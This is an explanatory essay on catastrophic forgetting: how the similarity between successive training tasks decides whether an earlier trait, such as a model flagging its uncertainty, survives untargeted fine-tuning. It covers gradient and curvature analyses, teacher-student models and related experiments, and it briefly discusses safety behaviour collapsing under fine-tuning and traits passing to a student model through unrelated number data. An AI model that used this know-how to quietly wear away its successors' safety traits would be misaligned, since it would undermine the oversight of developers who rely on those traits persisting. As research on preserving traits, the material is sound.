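# Similarity Between Successive Training Tasks and the Survival of Earlier Traits

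## The question and the ideas it rests on

Suppose a company has a language model that tells users when it is unsure of an answer. The company wants a better programming assistant, so it trains the model further on a large amount of code, without trying to remove or preserve this habit. The question is whether the model will still tell users when it is unsure after the new training.

The habit is a trait, meaning a stable tendency in how a model behaves. The new model is a successor of the old one, and the code training is untargeted because its purpose had nothing to do with the trait. A trait persists by default if it survives such training without anyone protecting it. Traits may not persist this way, because neural networks that learn one thing and then another often lose part of the first. How much they lose depends on how similar the two things are, and in many experiments they lose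 the most when the similarity is moderate. Whether traits persist by default will matter more if AI systems come to train their own successors with few people watching what changes.

Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder by continuing to train a general model, Qwen2.5, on code. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared specialised models like this one with the general models they were trained from and found low to moderate losses of general knowledge. Reading the answers by hand, they also noticed that training on code had changed how a model answered questions unrelated to code. Asked who was president of the US, a coder model might answer and then continue into code. It also followed instructions about format or role less closely. A few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

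### How a language model learns

A neural network turns an input into an output through layer upon layer of arithmetic. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, often billions of them in a language model, and they hold whatever the model has learned. The loss is a single number for how wrong the model's outputs are on a set of training examples. The gradient gives, for all the weights at once, the direction of change that would raise the loss fastest. Training moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, over and over. If θ stands for the weights, η for the size of the step and L for the loss on the task at hand, one step is:

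θ(new) = θ − η∇L(θ)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses this formula to explain forgetting. L is the loss on the new task only, so if a step makes the model worse at an old task, no term in the formula counteracts that.

Each layer between a network's input and output produces a list of numbers that represents the input. Researchers commonly treat this representation as a mixture of features. A feature is a pattern the network detects, such as "yellow", and corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. Later layers have to extract the features they need. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) calls this extraction a readout and shows that a feature can survive in good condition while the readout no longer matches it. Realigning the readout then recovers the lost performance.

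Language models go through several stages of training. In pretraining, which comes first and is usually by far the largest, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Developers sometimes then train it on a narrower set of documents before any fine-tuning, a stage called midtraining. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example responses, and according to *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) it is the standard way to adapt a language model to a field such as mathematics. In reinforcement learning, the model typically writes its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Responses sampled from the current model are called on-policy data.

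LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources. It freezes an original weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition, so that the layer uses W₀ + (α/r)BA. B and A are thin matrices, the rank r is their narrow dimension, and α controls the strength of the addition. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, rank 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The model's old behaviour can change even though W₀ doesn't, because the layer uses the sum.

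### The discovery of catastrophic forgetting

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported in 1989 that small networks lose old learning abruptly. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes their best-known experiment. A network learned the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one until it got them all right, then started on the 17 that involve adding two. Within one to five rounds of the new sums, its score on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by round 15 the network got none of the old sums right. At first it even got worse at 1+2 and 2+1, though these belong to both sets.

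McCloskey and Cohen's other experiment copied a study of human memory. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood had people learn pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. People forgot the old pairs gradually, and still recalled about half of them after an amount of new learning that left the network with almost none. Yet the same network could learn both lists when it trained on them together, so the forgetting came from the order of training and not from a lack of capacity.

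Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned material across a range of networks. He also found that as the networks learned more, they did not get steadily better at telling studied items from unstudied ones, and sometimes got worse. French attributes the problem to the single set of shared weights, which is also what lets a network generalise from one example to another.

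The problem did not go away as networks grew. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes deep networks as almost completely lacking the human ability to keep learning without losing earlier skills. This description is hard to reconcile with the modest losses that Harmon and colleagues measured in language models that companies release. The collapse from 100% to nothing shows what can happen in a small network with no protection against forgetting, but it would be a poor guide to how much a large model forgets after an ordinary update.

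### How to measure what a model has lost

The basic measure of forgetting is performance before the later training minus performance after it. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) uses error instead, so it subtracts error on the old task at the switch from error some time after the switch. For a longer sequence, the formula in *Continual Learning of Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2022) takes each earlier task's accuracy just after the model learned it, subtracts its accuracy after the last task, and averages the differences. A negative result means that later training improved performance on the earlier tasks.

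Average accuracy can hide forgetting, because a model that loses ten correct answers and gains ten others has the same accuracy as before. Harmon and colleagues therefore count the individual questions that flip from right to wrong, and subtract the flips that guessing alone would produce. Without this correction, two models guessing at random on two-option questions would show 25% forgetting (0.5 × 0.5), even though neither had learned the answers.

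A low score after training also doesn't show what happened inside the network. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) measured how long a network took to relearn the old material, and found that a network with no correct answers left could often recover them very quickly. French adds that later work found cases of deeper loss. A behaviour is suppressed, rather than erased, when it disappears but its internal basis remains. Given the relearning results, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* is too strong as a general account when it defines catastrophic forgetting as outright destruction of the old knowledge, irreversible without retraining. The difference matters in practice because a suppressed trait could come back after a little further training or under a different prompt.

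### Four meanings of "similar"

Any claim that similar tasks interfere more, or less, depends on what "similar" means. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, point out that similarity can be a property of the data, of the way someone divided the data into tasks, or of the network that learns them. Tasks that are similar in one of these senses may not be similar in another, and papers usually don't say which one they mean. Four senses are useful for studying traits.

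Subject matter is what a person would say the tasks are about. Feature similarity is how alike the network's internal representations of the two tasks' inputs are. Readout similarity is how alike the two tasks' required mappings from features to answers are. Gradient overlap is how far training on each task would push the weights in the same direction, measured with an inner product or a cosine. A small step that improves one task also improves the other if the overlap is positive, and worsens it if the overlap is negative.

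Barnes and Underwood's word lists show that two tasks can be similar in some of these ways and different in others. Both lists pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, so the subject matter is the same. The syllables are also the same, so a network would represent the inputs almost identically. But a syllable such as "dax" needs a different adjective in the second list. Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, distinguishes this situation, familiar features with new outputs, from the reverse, new features with familiar outputs. A single score combining feature and output similarity could be the same for both situations, though the network faces a different problem in each.

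An experiment in *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) takes the word-list case to its extreme. A network of adjustable resistors learned one task and then a variant of it, which the experimenters could set anywhere from identical to contradictory. The inputs were the same at both extremes. When the targets were opposite, the two tasks' gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions and the network forgot the most. When the tasks were identical, the gradients lined up, and the extra training if anything slightly improved performance on the old task. Gradient overlap tracked forgetting in this experiment, but it describes the network at only one moment in training, and the paper warns against treating it as a complete theory of forgetting.

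Similarity of subject matter is the easiest kind to judge and probably the least dependable. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained image classifiers on animals and objects and got results that seemed to conflict. A network that had first learned to tell two objects apart forgot less when its next task also involved objects. But when a network had first learned two animals and two objects together, later training on objects hurt its old object classes more than its animal classes. They explain the difference by what each network had learned to represent. A network trained only on objects has no reason to represent animals differently from objects, but one trained to classify both learns to separate them, and that separation protects the animal classes during later training on objects. How similar two tasks are to a network therefore depends partly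 on its earlier training, so it can't be judged from the names of the tasks alone.

In the coding assistant, writing code and flagging doubt may share a good deal inside the model, even though they seem unrelated as subjects. For instance, the features that register an uncertain answer might also be active when the model chooses between two ways to write a function.

### Traits and how a successor comes by them

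Most research on forgetting concerns facts and skills. A fact is a single item, and Harmon and colleagues stress that facts are not interchangeable, since remembering one president does not make up for forgetting another. A skill, such as arithmetic, is the ability to solve a whole class of problems. A trait is what a model tends to do when several responses are possible. Often none of these responses is the correct one, so researchers ask the same kind of question many times and count how often the tendency appears. They sometimes plant a behaviour in a model on purpose, so that they know exactly what to look for afterwards, and call that model a model organism.

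A trait can therefore vanish while every relevant ability stays intact. A model that stops refusing dangerous requests may still be able to explain why it should refuse them. Results about lost facts and skills are thus indirect evidence about traits. All three are lost through changes to shared weights, but the size of the effect may differ.

A successor can inherit a trait through weights or through training data. A successor that starts as a copy of the old model has the trait from the beginning, and the trait has to survive further training. If the successor instead learns from text that the old model wrote, it has to pick up the trait from that text. Developers combine the two, as with DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, which started from the weights of Qwen and Llama models and learned from answers that DeepSeek-R1 had written.

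The data route can work even when the text has no visible connection with the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal and then have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output containing anything besides numbers, and fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining examples. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the teacher's. In one setting, a student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, against 8.9% without the training. The figure was 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen during fine-tuning. The effect also depended on the LoRA rank, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. So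 a trait can pass through unrelated data, but this route seems fragile, and a successor that inherits the weights has a considerable advantage in keeping the trait.

### Two rival predictions

One prediction is that training on an unrelated task does not change an earlier trait. The best support for this is mathematical. In a simplified network that Masip and colleagues analyse, a feature that is never active during the new task receives no gradient, so plain training does not change it. Modern language models are also often overparameterised, meaning they have many more weights than they need to fit the training data, which should let them learn a new task without overwriting what they learned before. On this view, a trait is at risk only when the new task uses the same features in a conflicting way.

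The rival prediction, called wash-out, is that traits wear away unless training maintains them. The same analysis gives it some support. Many training recipes include weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, and Masip and colleagues show that it can fade features that the new task leaves idle. They also describe features that are active during the new task but useless for it, so nothing in the new training preserves them. A feature for flagging doubt could easily be active but useless during code training. The guarantee of safety holds exactly only if the two tasks share no active features, and two large collections of ordinary text can hardly meet that condition.

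The predictions differ on how the length and subject of later training affect the trait. Suppose researchers train copies of one model on code, each for longer than the last, and test each copy for the trait. If unrelated training is harmless, the trait should appear about as often in the copy trained longest as in the copy trained least, and any losses should occur where the new task conflicts with the trait. If neglect is enough to weaken the trait, it should appear less often the longer a copy is trained, and using poetry instead of code should make little difference.

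## How one round of training disturbs another

Both predictions depend on how a training step for one task changes the loss on another. For a small step, basic calculus gives this change.

### The first-order rule

Call the old task A and the new task B. Their losses are L_A and L_B, and the gradients of these losses at the current weights θ are g_A and g_B. A step on the new task moves the weights by −ηg_B. Over such a short distance the old loss is close to a straight slope, so its change is about the inner product of the slope and the move:

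L_A(θ − ηg_B) − L_A(θ) ≈ −η(g_A · g_B)

Suppose a network has two weights, the old gradient is (2, 1) and the step size is 0.01. If the new gradient is (1, 1), the inner product is 2 + 1 = 3, and the old loss falls by about 0.03. If it is (1, −3), the inner product is 2 − 3 = −1, and the old loss rises by about 0.01. If it is (1, −2), the inner product is zero, and the old loss barely changes. Both weights still move, but the benefit from one cancels the harm from the other. Two tasks can therefore use the same weights without interfering, at least for one small step.

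*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) calls the positive case transfer and the negative case interference, and proposes a training objective that favours positive products. According to *Does RoBERTa Perform Better than BERT in Continual Learning* (2024), tasks with nothing to transfer should have a product of about zero, which expresses mathematically the prediction that unrelated training is harmless.

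Applying the rule to a trait requires a loss for that trait. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use the average log-probability a model gives to a set of ideal responses. For the coding assistant, these could be answers that admit doubt when appropriate. The loss rises when such answers become less likely.

The rule also explains why it helps to mix old examples into the new training data (replay). Each step then follows a blend of old and new gradients, and with enough old data the inner product can stop being negative. Du (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay*, proves this for an old task whose gradient conflicts with the new task's but not with the average gradient of all the past tasks. When a network learned to classify rotated digits two at a time, replay cut the average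 drop in accuracy from 35.2 points to 11.7. On flight records in date order, performance did not drop even without replay. Du attributes the difference to conflicting gradients, though the experiments recorded only accuracy and error.

### Curvature

If training on the old task went well, the weights are near a minimum of the old loss, where g_A is close to zero. The first-order rule then predicts almost no forgetting from any new task, yet networks do forget tasks they have learned well. What the rule leaves out is that the slope itself changes as the weights move. For a total displacement δ, a better approximation is:

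L_A(θ + δ) − L_A(θ) ≈ g_A · δ + ½ δᵀH_Aδ

The Hessian, H_A, is the table of second derivatives of the old loss, and δᵀH_Aδ is the curvature of the old loss along δ multiplied by the squared length of δ. At a minimum of the old loss, the first term is zero, so the harm depends on how far the weights move and how sharply the old loss curves in that direction. A move of length 0.1 raises the old loss by 0.5 if the curvature is 100, but by only 0.00005 if it is 0.01.

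Measuring gradient overlap at the start of the new training can miss this damage because the old gradient is zero at that point. The first step changes the old gradient to about −ηH_Ag_B, whose inner product with g_B is −η g_BᵀH_Ag_B. This is negative wherever the old loss curves upwards along g_B, so a second step in the same direction conflicts with the old task even though the first did not.

In *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020) derived an upper limit on the damage to an old task when the network has reached a minimum of that task's loss. The limit is ½λ‖δ‖², where λ is the largest curvature at the minimum and δ is the change in the weights. They then trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently in each of two tasks. Some training used settings meant to produce flatter minima,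 such as dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and a decaying learning rate. The forgetting score was 1.61 with these settings for both tasks, 4.77 for the first task only, 12.45 for the second only, and 19.37 for neither. Most of the protection therefore came from how the network had learned the first task.

The shares of the damage that come from slope and curvature depend on how well the network learned the old task. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, measured both in small image classifiers. In the networks that reached 97–99% accuracy, the old task's gradient was only 2–7% as long as the new task's, and curvature accounted for 65–90% of the estimated damage after 20 steps. When each task had its own outputs, a small convolutional network that got stuck at 78% accuracy had an old-task gradient 94% as long as the new task's, and slope caused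 57% of the damage.

A trait may be closer to this half-learned case. Developers train a model for many things at once, so its habit of flagging doubt may not be at the minimum of its own loss. If it isn't, direct conflict between gradients could matter more for traits than the results on well-learned skills suggest.

Curvature also makes forgetting depend on the order of the tasks. *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning* (2022) measures the old task's curvature along the new task's gradient, and finds that it can be low for one order of two tasks and high for the reverse. A symmetric similarity score, such as the inner product of the two tasks' gradients at given weights, can't capture this difference.

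One remedy is to restrict fine-tuning to directions in which the loss on the old task is flat. *PLATE* (2026) derives this as a design principle, but notes that the curvature of that loss is hard to estimate reliably without the old task's data. People are unlikely to have kept such data for a trait they never thought to protect.

### Shared features

Gradients and Hessians are hard to relate to what two tasks have in common. Ramasesh and colleagues make the connection with a simplified network in which only the last layer learns during the second task. They chose this simplification because the later layers had changed most in their image experiments. The output is a weighted sum of fixed features, f(x) = Σ wᵢφᵢ(x), and one step on the new task changes the output for an old input x by:

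Δf(x) = −η Σ K(x, x′) e(x′)

The sum runs over the new training examples x′. K(x, x′) = Σ φᵢ(x)φᵢ(x′) is the feature overlap between the old input and a new one. The other factor, e(x′), is the derivative of the new loss with respect to the output, so it gives the direction and strength of the correction that the new example calls for. It follows that

|Δf(x)| ≤ η ‖K(x)‖ ‖e‖

where K(x) lists the overlaps of x with all the new examples and e lists the corrections. If an old input shares no features with any new input, its output can't move at all. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) applies the same idea inside a network. If a change ΔW to a layer's weights satisfies ΔWx = 0 for the old inputs x, then the layer's output for them stays the same.

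So in this model overlap is necessary for forgetting but not sufficient. Ramasesh and colleagues give the example of a second task identical to the first, where overlap is greatest but the extra training only continues the old training. The corrections from different new examples can also cancel each other out.

Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, replace the bound with an exact formula for training to completion under squared error, again with frozen features:

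Δf_A = −K_AB K_BB⁻¹ r_B

Here Δf_A is the change in the old outputs, K_AB holds the overlaps between old and new inputs, and r_B is the model's error on the new task before training. K_BB holds the overlaps among the new inputs, and its inverse prevents double counting when several new examples require the same correction. If the model already gets the new task right, r_B is zero and the old outputs don't change, however much the tasks overlap. On a frozen ResNet-18, a standard image network, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of 0.994. The formula is only a local approximation for LoRA or full fine-tuning, because those also change the features.

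Hidekel and Raviv also found that the damage was concentrated. On two small image benchmarks, between one and six directions in the space of old outputs accounted for 50–90% of the squared change. A model could therefore keep most of its old behaviour while changing a great deal in a few respects.

Kwapong's experiments show how much the output units affect forgetting when the images stay the same. After training on a new pair of digits, accuracy on the old pair dropped by an average of 1.3 points when each pair had its own two output units, and by 35.0 points when all pairs shared the same two. With separate units, training on the new pair doesn't change the old pair's readout, so any forgetting must come from changes in the shared hidden layers.

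### An example with two weights

The smallest useful case has two weights and an output of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task 1 has one input, (1, 0), with target 1. Starting from zero, training moves the weights to (1, 0), which fits the task exactly. Task 2 has one input, (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is now the angle between the two inputs. The feature overlap is cos θ, so the inputs are identical at 0° and have no overlap at 90°.

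Suppose first that both targets come from one rule with weights (1, 1). The target for task 2 is then cos θ + sin θ. The network currently outputs cos θ, so it falls short by sin θ. Gradient descent can only move the weights along the new input, and it stops when it has made up the shortfall:

w = (1, 0) + sin θ (cos θ, sin θ) = (1 + sin θ cos θ, sin²θ)

The output on task 1 is the first weight, which should be 1. The squared error is therefore sin²θ cos²θ, or sin²(2θ)/4. It is zero at 0°, rises to 0.25 at 45° and returns to zero at 90°.

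Now suppose that task 2 requires the output 0 instead. The network overshoots by cos θ, and correcting this gives:

w = (1, 0) − cos θ (cos θ, sin θ) = (sin²θ, −sin θ cos θ)

The squared error on task 1 is (1 − sin²θ)², or cos⁴θ. It only rises as the inputs become more alike, so it has no peak at intermediate similarity.

| Angle between inputs | Old error if one rule fits both | Old error if task 2 requires 0 |
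|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 45° | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60° | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |

In both cases the error on task 1, before squaring, is the overlap multiplied by the network's initial error on task 2. When one rule fits both tasks, greater similarity increases the overlap but reduces the initial error, so the product is largest at intermediate similarity. When the second task contradicts the first, the overlap and the initial error both increase with similarity, so the product does too and there is no intermediate peak.

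Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, prove the compatible case for linear models with any number of weights. Two tasks with many examples have several angles between them, and for one pass through the tasks each angle contributes cos²θ(1 − cos²θ), the same curve as above. The angle with the largest contribution sets the upper limit on forgetting. Forgetting is zero for every choice of compatible targets exactly when every angle is 0° or 90°.

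They assume that one rule of limited size fits both tasks. The limit matters because tasks that share a solution can still behave like contradictory ones when that solution requires large weights. In the two-weight example, some pair of weights satisfies both tasks at every angle except 0°, even when task 2 requires the output 0. But at 5° the second weight would have to be about −11, and its magnitude grows without limit as the angle shrinks.

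For the coding assistant, the effect would depend largely on the new examples. If they call for no doubt, one model can keep the old habit and still fit the new data, and moderate overlap is more dangerous than high overlap. If they include hard questions with confident answers, they contradict the habit, and greater overlap does it more harm.

### The argument from high dimensions

If training updates pointed in random directions, unrelated training would rarely disturb a trait that depends on only a few sensitive directions in the space of weights. Two random directions in a space with very many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. With a billion weights, the cosine between them is typically about 0.00003.

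Springer and colleagues reject this argument, but they state it precisely. If an update points in a random direction in a space of n weights, the share of its squared length within any fixed set of d directions is about d/n. With a thousand sensitive directions and a billion weights, that share is one in a million. Mirzadeh and colleagues reasoned similarly in 2020 when they suggested treating the new task's displacement as random relative to the old task's curvature.

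The assumption that updates are random is weak, because training computes each update by passing signals through the same network that holds the old learning. In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained image networks of several designs on one task, computed the curvature of the loss on that task, and then began training on a second task. Nearly 10% of the update's squared length fell along the 0.06% of directions with the sharpest curvature, compared with about 0.06% for a random update.

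To measure the harm, they divide the old loss's curvature along the real update by its average curvature over random directions. They call this ratio α, and near a minimum of the old loss it gives:

forgetting ≈ ½ × α × (length of update)² × average curvature

A random update has α = 1. The measured values were on the order of 1,000 and stayed large through the 80 steps the researchers tracked. Random updates of the same size caused negligible forgetting. The first-order estimate captured little of the rise in the old loss and sometimes predicted a fall, whereas the second-order estimate matched the rise well early in the new training.

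Similar data can't fully explain the alignment, which also appeared when a network learned to classify images and then to judge the sentiment of sentences, and which grew with depth when the data stayed the same. Peng and colleagues trace the alignment to the weights learned on the old task. These tend to be low-rank, meaning that each layer passes signals strongly along a few directions and almost blocks the rest. To compute the gradient for one layer, training combines the input, as transformed by the earlier layers, with the error that comes back through the later layers. These layers confine both signals mostly to a few directions. The old loss is most sensitive in the same directions, because the old task's signals go through the same layers. The update and the sensitive directions therefore share a small subspace, where they can easily line up.

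The low-rank effect depends on neighbouring layers. In their theory and experiments, it is absent with one layer and appears with two, so neither the two-weight example nor the frozen-feature model could show it.

They also tested the explanation by restricting the direction of the updates. Gradient projection, which keeps updates away from the directions that old inputs use, lowered α from about 1,000 to about 100. Their own method, which applies a similar restriction to the errors coming back through the later layers, lowered α further. On a sequence of ten image tasks, adding their method to one projection method reduced the average drop in accuracy from 8.4 points to 1.4. The updates were no smaller and the old loss was no flatter, so the change in direction is the likely cause of the improvement.

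This is good evidence that the argument from high dimensions does not always hold, but it comes from fairly small networks with no pretraining. The proof covers only linear networks and only the first step of new training, and it assumes that the new inputs are a random rotation of the old ones. The value of α could be quite different in a large language model.

Springer and colleagues give another reason for doubt, this one about language models. They grant that the first update may miss the sensitive directions, but as the weights move, the curvature of the new loss changes its gradient and can bend the path towards those directions. Early in training, movement into them then grows with the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of that movement. The damage therefore grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies it by 16. However, their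 theorem assumes that the path bends this way, and they did not measure the bending in a language model because it would have taken too much computation. Their description of the damage as "structurally inevitable" applies only where that assumption holds.

They did measure the overlap between the final weight changes and the directions most sensitive for safety, in two language models with about 1.7 and 3 billion weights. With full fine-tuning, most of the datasets that made the models more harmful had higher overlap scores than the benign ones. With LoRA, there was no clear relation. The score also rises with the size of the weight change, so a high score may partly reflect a large update rather than an unusually harmful direction.

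A trait that nobody protects may be more likely to survive because the update is small than because of the update's direction. The factor α compares the damage from a real update with the damage from a random one, so even if α is a thousand, the real update can do little damage when a random one would do very little. Along a given direction, an update one tenth as long does about one hundredth of the damage. A brief round of fine-tuning might therefore leave the assistant's habit almost intact even if every step moved partly along the directions that support it.

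## Mathematical models of task similarity and forgetting

In the example with two weights, forgetting peaked at moderate similarity when one rule fitted both tasks, and rose steadily with similarity when the tasks contradicted each other. Real networks have far too many weights to work out such a result by hand. Researchers therefore study models that are larger than the example but still simple enough to yield a formula for forgetting at every degree of similarity. An experiment measures forgetting only at the settings tested. Researchers can also vary one kind of similarity in a solvable model and hold the rest fixed, whereas a change to real data usually alters several things together.

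Many of these models consist of a teacher and a student. The teacher is a network with fixed, usually random weights. The researcher feeds it random inputs and trains a second network, the student, to reproduce its outputs. This teacher only defines a task, unlike the language models that write training data for their successors. Two teachers define two tasks, and the researcher knows exactly how similar the tasks are because they chose the weights of both teachers. The student can also have enough units to match both teachers, so that a lack of capacity can't be the cause of any forgetting.

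### Linear regression

In linear regression, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Evron and colleagues describe forgetting in this model geometrically. If the model has more weights than a task needs, many settings of the weights fit the task perfectly, and these form a flat surface in the space of all settings. Gradient descent moves the weights to the nearest point on that surface. Learning a second task then moves them to the nearest point on that task's surface, and forgetting depends on how far this takes them from the first surface. If the two tasks share a solution, forgetting is greatest when their surfaces meet at 45°.

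They also studied longer sequences and found that forgetting can be catastrophic when the order of tasks is unrestricted, but not when the same tasks keep returning, either in a fixed cycle or at random. The result for returning tasks doesn't cover a trait that is never trained again.

Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, asked how the peak depends on the number of spare weights. The first task in their model can have any inputs, and they make the second by rotating those inputs and keeping the answers, much as a common benchmark shuffles the pixels of digit images and keeps the labels. The rotation acts on a random part of the input space, covering a share x of its dimensions. The tasks are identical at x = 0 and as different as a random rotation can make them at x = 1. The model learns each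 task to completion, with no protection against forgetting.

Their formula gives the average forgetting over random rotations, for the least favourable data. In a model with a huge surplus of weights, it reduces to:

forgetting = x²(1 − x)²

This is zero at both ends and highest at x = 0.5. The two-weight example gives the same curve if the second input has the same target as the first, 1. The network then outputs cos θ for the second input, which is too low by 1 − cos θ. Correcting this changes the old output by cos θ(1 − cos θ), and the error is the square of that change. When there are very many dimensions, the cosine of the angle between an input's old and rotated directions is about 1 − x for almost every input, and substituting 1 − x for cos θ gives the formula.

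At the opposite extreme, the model has only just enough weights to fit the data. Forgetting is then 2x, so it falls steadily as the tasks become more similar. Exactly one setting of the weights fits each task, so learning the second task replaces the first solution entirely. Forgetting equals the squared distance between the two solutions, which grows with the share of dimensions that the rotation affects.

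The full formula covers the cases in between. The table gives its values for models with very many weights, scaled so that a model that has learned nothing has an error of 1.

| Weights per dimension of the data | 25% rotated | 50% rotated | 75% rotated | 100% rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

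Even with ten times as many weights as the data require, the least similar tasks still cause the most forgetting. With a hundred times as many, forgetting clearly peaks at moderate similarity. Going from ten to a hundred times makes almost no difference when half the dimensions rotate, but it removes most of the forgetting when all of them do. The peak therefore appears because extra weights reduce forgetting much more for dissimilar tasks than for moderately similar ones.

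The rows without a peak seem to conflict with the result that 45° is the worst angle. Goldfarb and colleagues resolve this by looking at what a random rotation does to a single input. In a small model with two dimensions, a completely random rotation leaves the input at about 45° to its old direction on average. In a large model with very many dimensions, the input ends up almost perpendicular to its old direction, which is harmless because the two barely overlap.

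Simulations with random rather than worst-case data gave the same pattern. Forgetting peaked at intermediate similarity in a model with 3,000 weights and was greatest for the least similar tasks in a model with 500 weights.

They also trained two-layer networks on images of digits and of handwritten letters. Each new task used the same images with a central square of pixels shuffled in a new way. In networks with 400 units per layer, forgetting was worst when the square was 16 to 24 pixels wide out of 28, or about a third to three quarters of the image. Smaller networks, with 20 units for digits or 40 for letters, had a weaker peak, and a full shuffle caused about as much forgetting as a partial one. The theory predicts a change in this direction, but it also predicts that forgetting in small networks falls steadily as tasks become more similar, which did not happen. Network width also differs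 from the surplus of weights in the formula.

### Two-layer networks

Unlike a linear model, a neural network learns which features to extract from its inputs. Lee and colleagues analysed this feature learning in a student network with two hidden units and two teacher networks with one hidden unit each. Their equations predict the student's error throughout training when the inputs have very many dimensions, and the predictions closely matched a simulation with 10,000 dimensions. The student had separate output weights for each task, so only changes to the shared features could cause forgetting.

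Forgetting was again worst when the teachers' features were moderately similar. When the features were identical, the student's error on the old task rose quickly at first, then fell and settled at a fairly low level. When they were unrelated, forgetting started later and stayed small.

Lee and colleagues then used wide networks to vary feature similarity and readout similarity separately. In one of their examples, a network sorts digits into odd and even, then into those up to 4 and those above 4. It could use the same features for both tasks, with different readouts. In another, a network counts blue squares and then red circles, which requires different features but could use the same readout. When they held one kind of similarity fixed and varied the other, forgetting usually peaked at intermediate levels of the one they varied.

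Which tasks caused the least forgetting depended on when it was measured. Peak forgetting during training was lowest for tasks with unrelated features and identical readouts, but forgetting at the end of training was lowest for identical tasks. Tasks that differed only slightly could cause a lot of forgetting that further training reversed. A developer who tested a half-trained successor for a trait might therefore find the trait missing, even though it would have returned by the end of training.

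A year later, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, proposed a mechanism for the peak in forgetting at moderate similarity. The title refers to Abraham Maslow's remark that people who have only a hammer treat everything as a nail. After the first task, one of the student's two units has specialised in that task and the other is almost idle. To learn a different task without forgetting, the student should leave the specialised unit unchanged and use the idle one. Gradient descent does roughly this when the tasks are unrelated. When they are identical, it keeps using the specialised unit, which causes no forgetting because that unit already has the right weights. When they are moderately similar, the specialised unit is partly useful for the new task, so gradient descent adjusts it, damaging performance on the old task, and makes up the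 difference with the idle unit.

The equations support this account. Just after the switch, greater similarity makes the specialised unit change faster and the idle unit change more slowly. The harm from fully reusing the specialised unit is greatest when the tasks are unrelated and falls as similarity increases. At intermediate similarity, reuse is both common and harmful. This is much the same trade-off as in the two-weight example.

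Some evidence also comes from real images. In a small network that classified pictures of clothing, the researchers switched off one hidden unit at a time to see how much each contributed. One or two units accounted for most of the network's performance on the first task, and the network relied on them more for the second task when the tasks were more similar. The researchers leave open whether the same trade-off occurs in other settings, where it might involve groups of units instead of single ones.

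Replay did not remove the peak, and moderately similar tasks remained the hardest even when the student trained on an old example at every step of the new training. On these tasks, the student did better if the researchers reset it and trained it on the same mixture of old and new examples from the start. Penalizing changes to weights that mattered for the old task also worked better than replay on moderately similar tasks, though replay was far better for identical or unrelated tasks.

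### Similar inputs that need different answers

A language model normally has one set of output weights for everything it writes, so a model with shared outputs is a closer comparison than one with separate outputs for each task. Hiratani solves a linear model of this kind. In each task, a few hidden variables generate both the input and the correct output. One random matrix turns the variables into the input, and another turns them into the output. The correlation between the two tasks' input matrices, a, is the feature similarity, and the correlation between their output matrices, b, is the readout similarity. If there are many more inputs than hidden variables and the model learns each task to completion:

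forgetting = a² × (1 − 2ab + a²)

A value of 1 again means the model does no better on the old task than it did before any training. The factor in brackets is the model's error on the second task before training on it. Forgetting is therefore the overlap multiplied by the initial error, as in the two-weight example, except that here both are squared.

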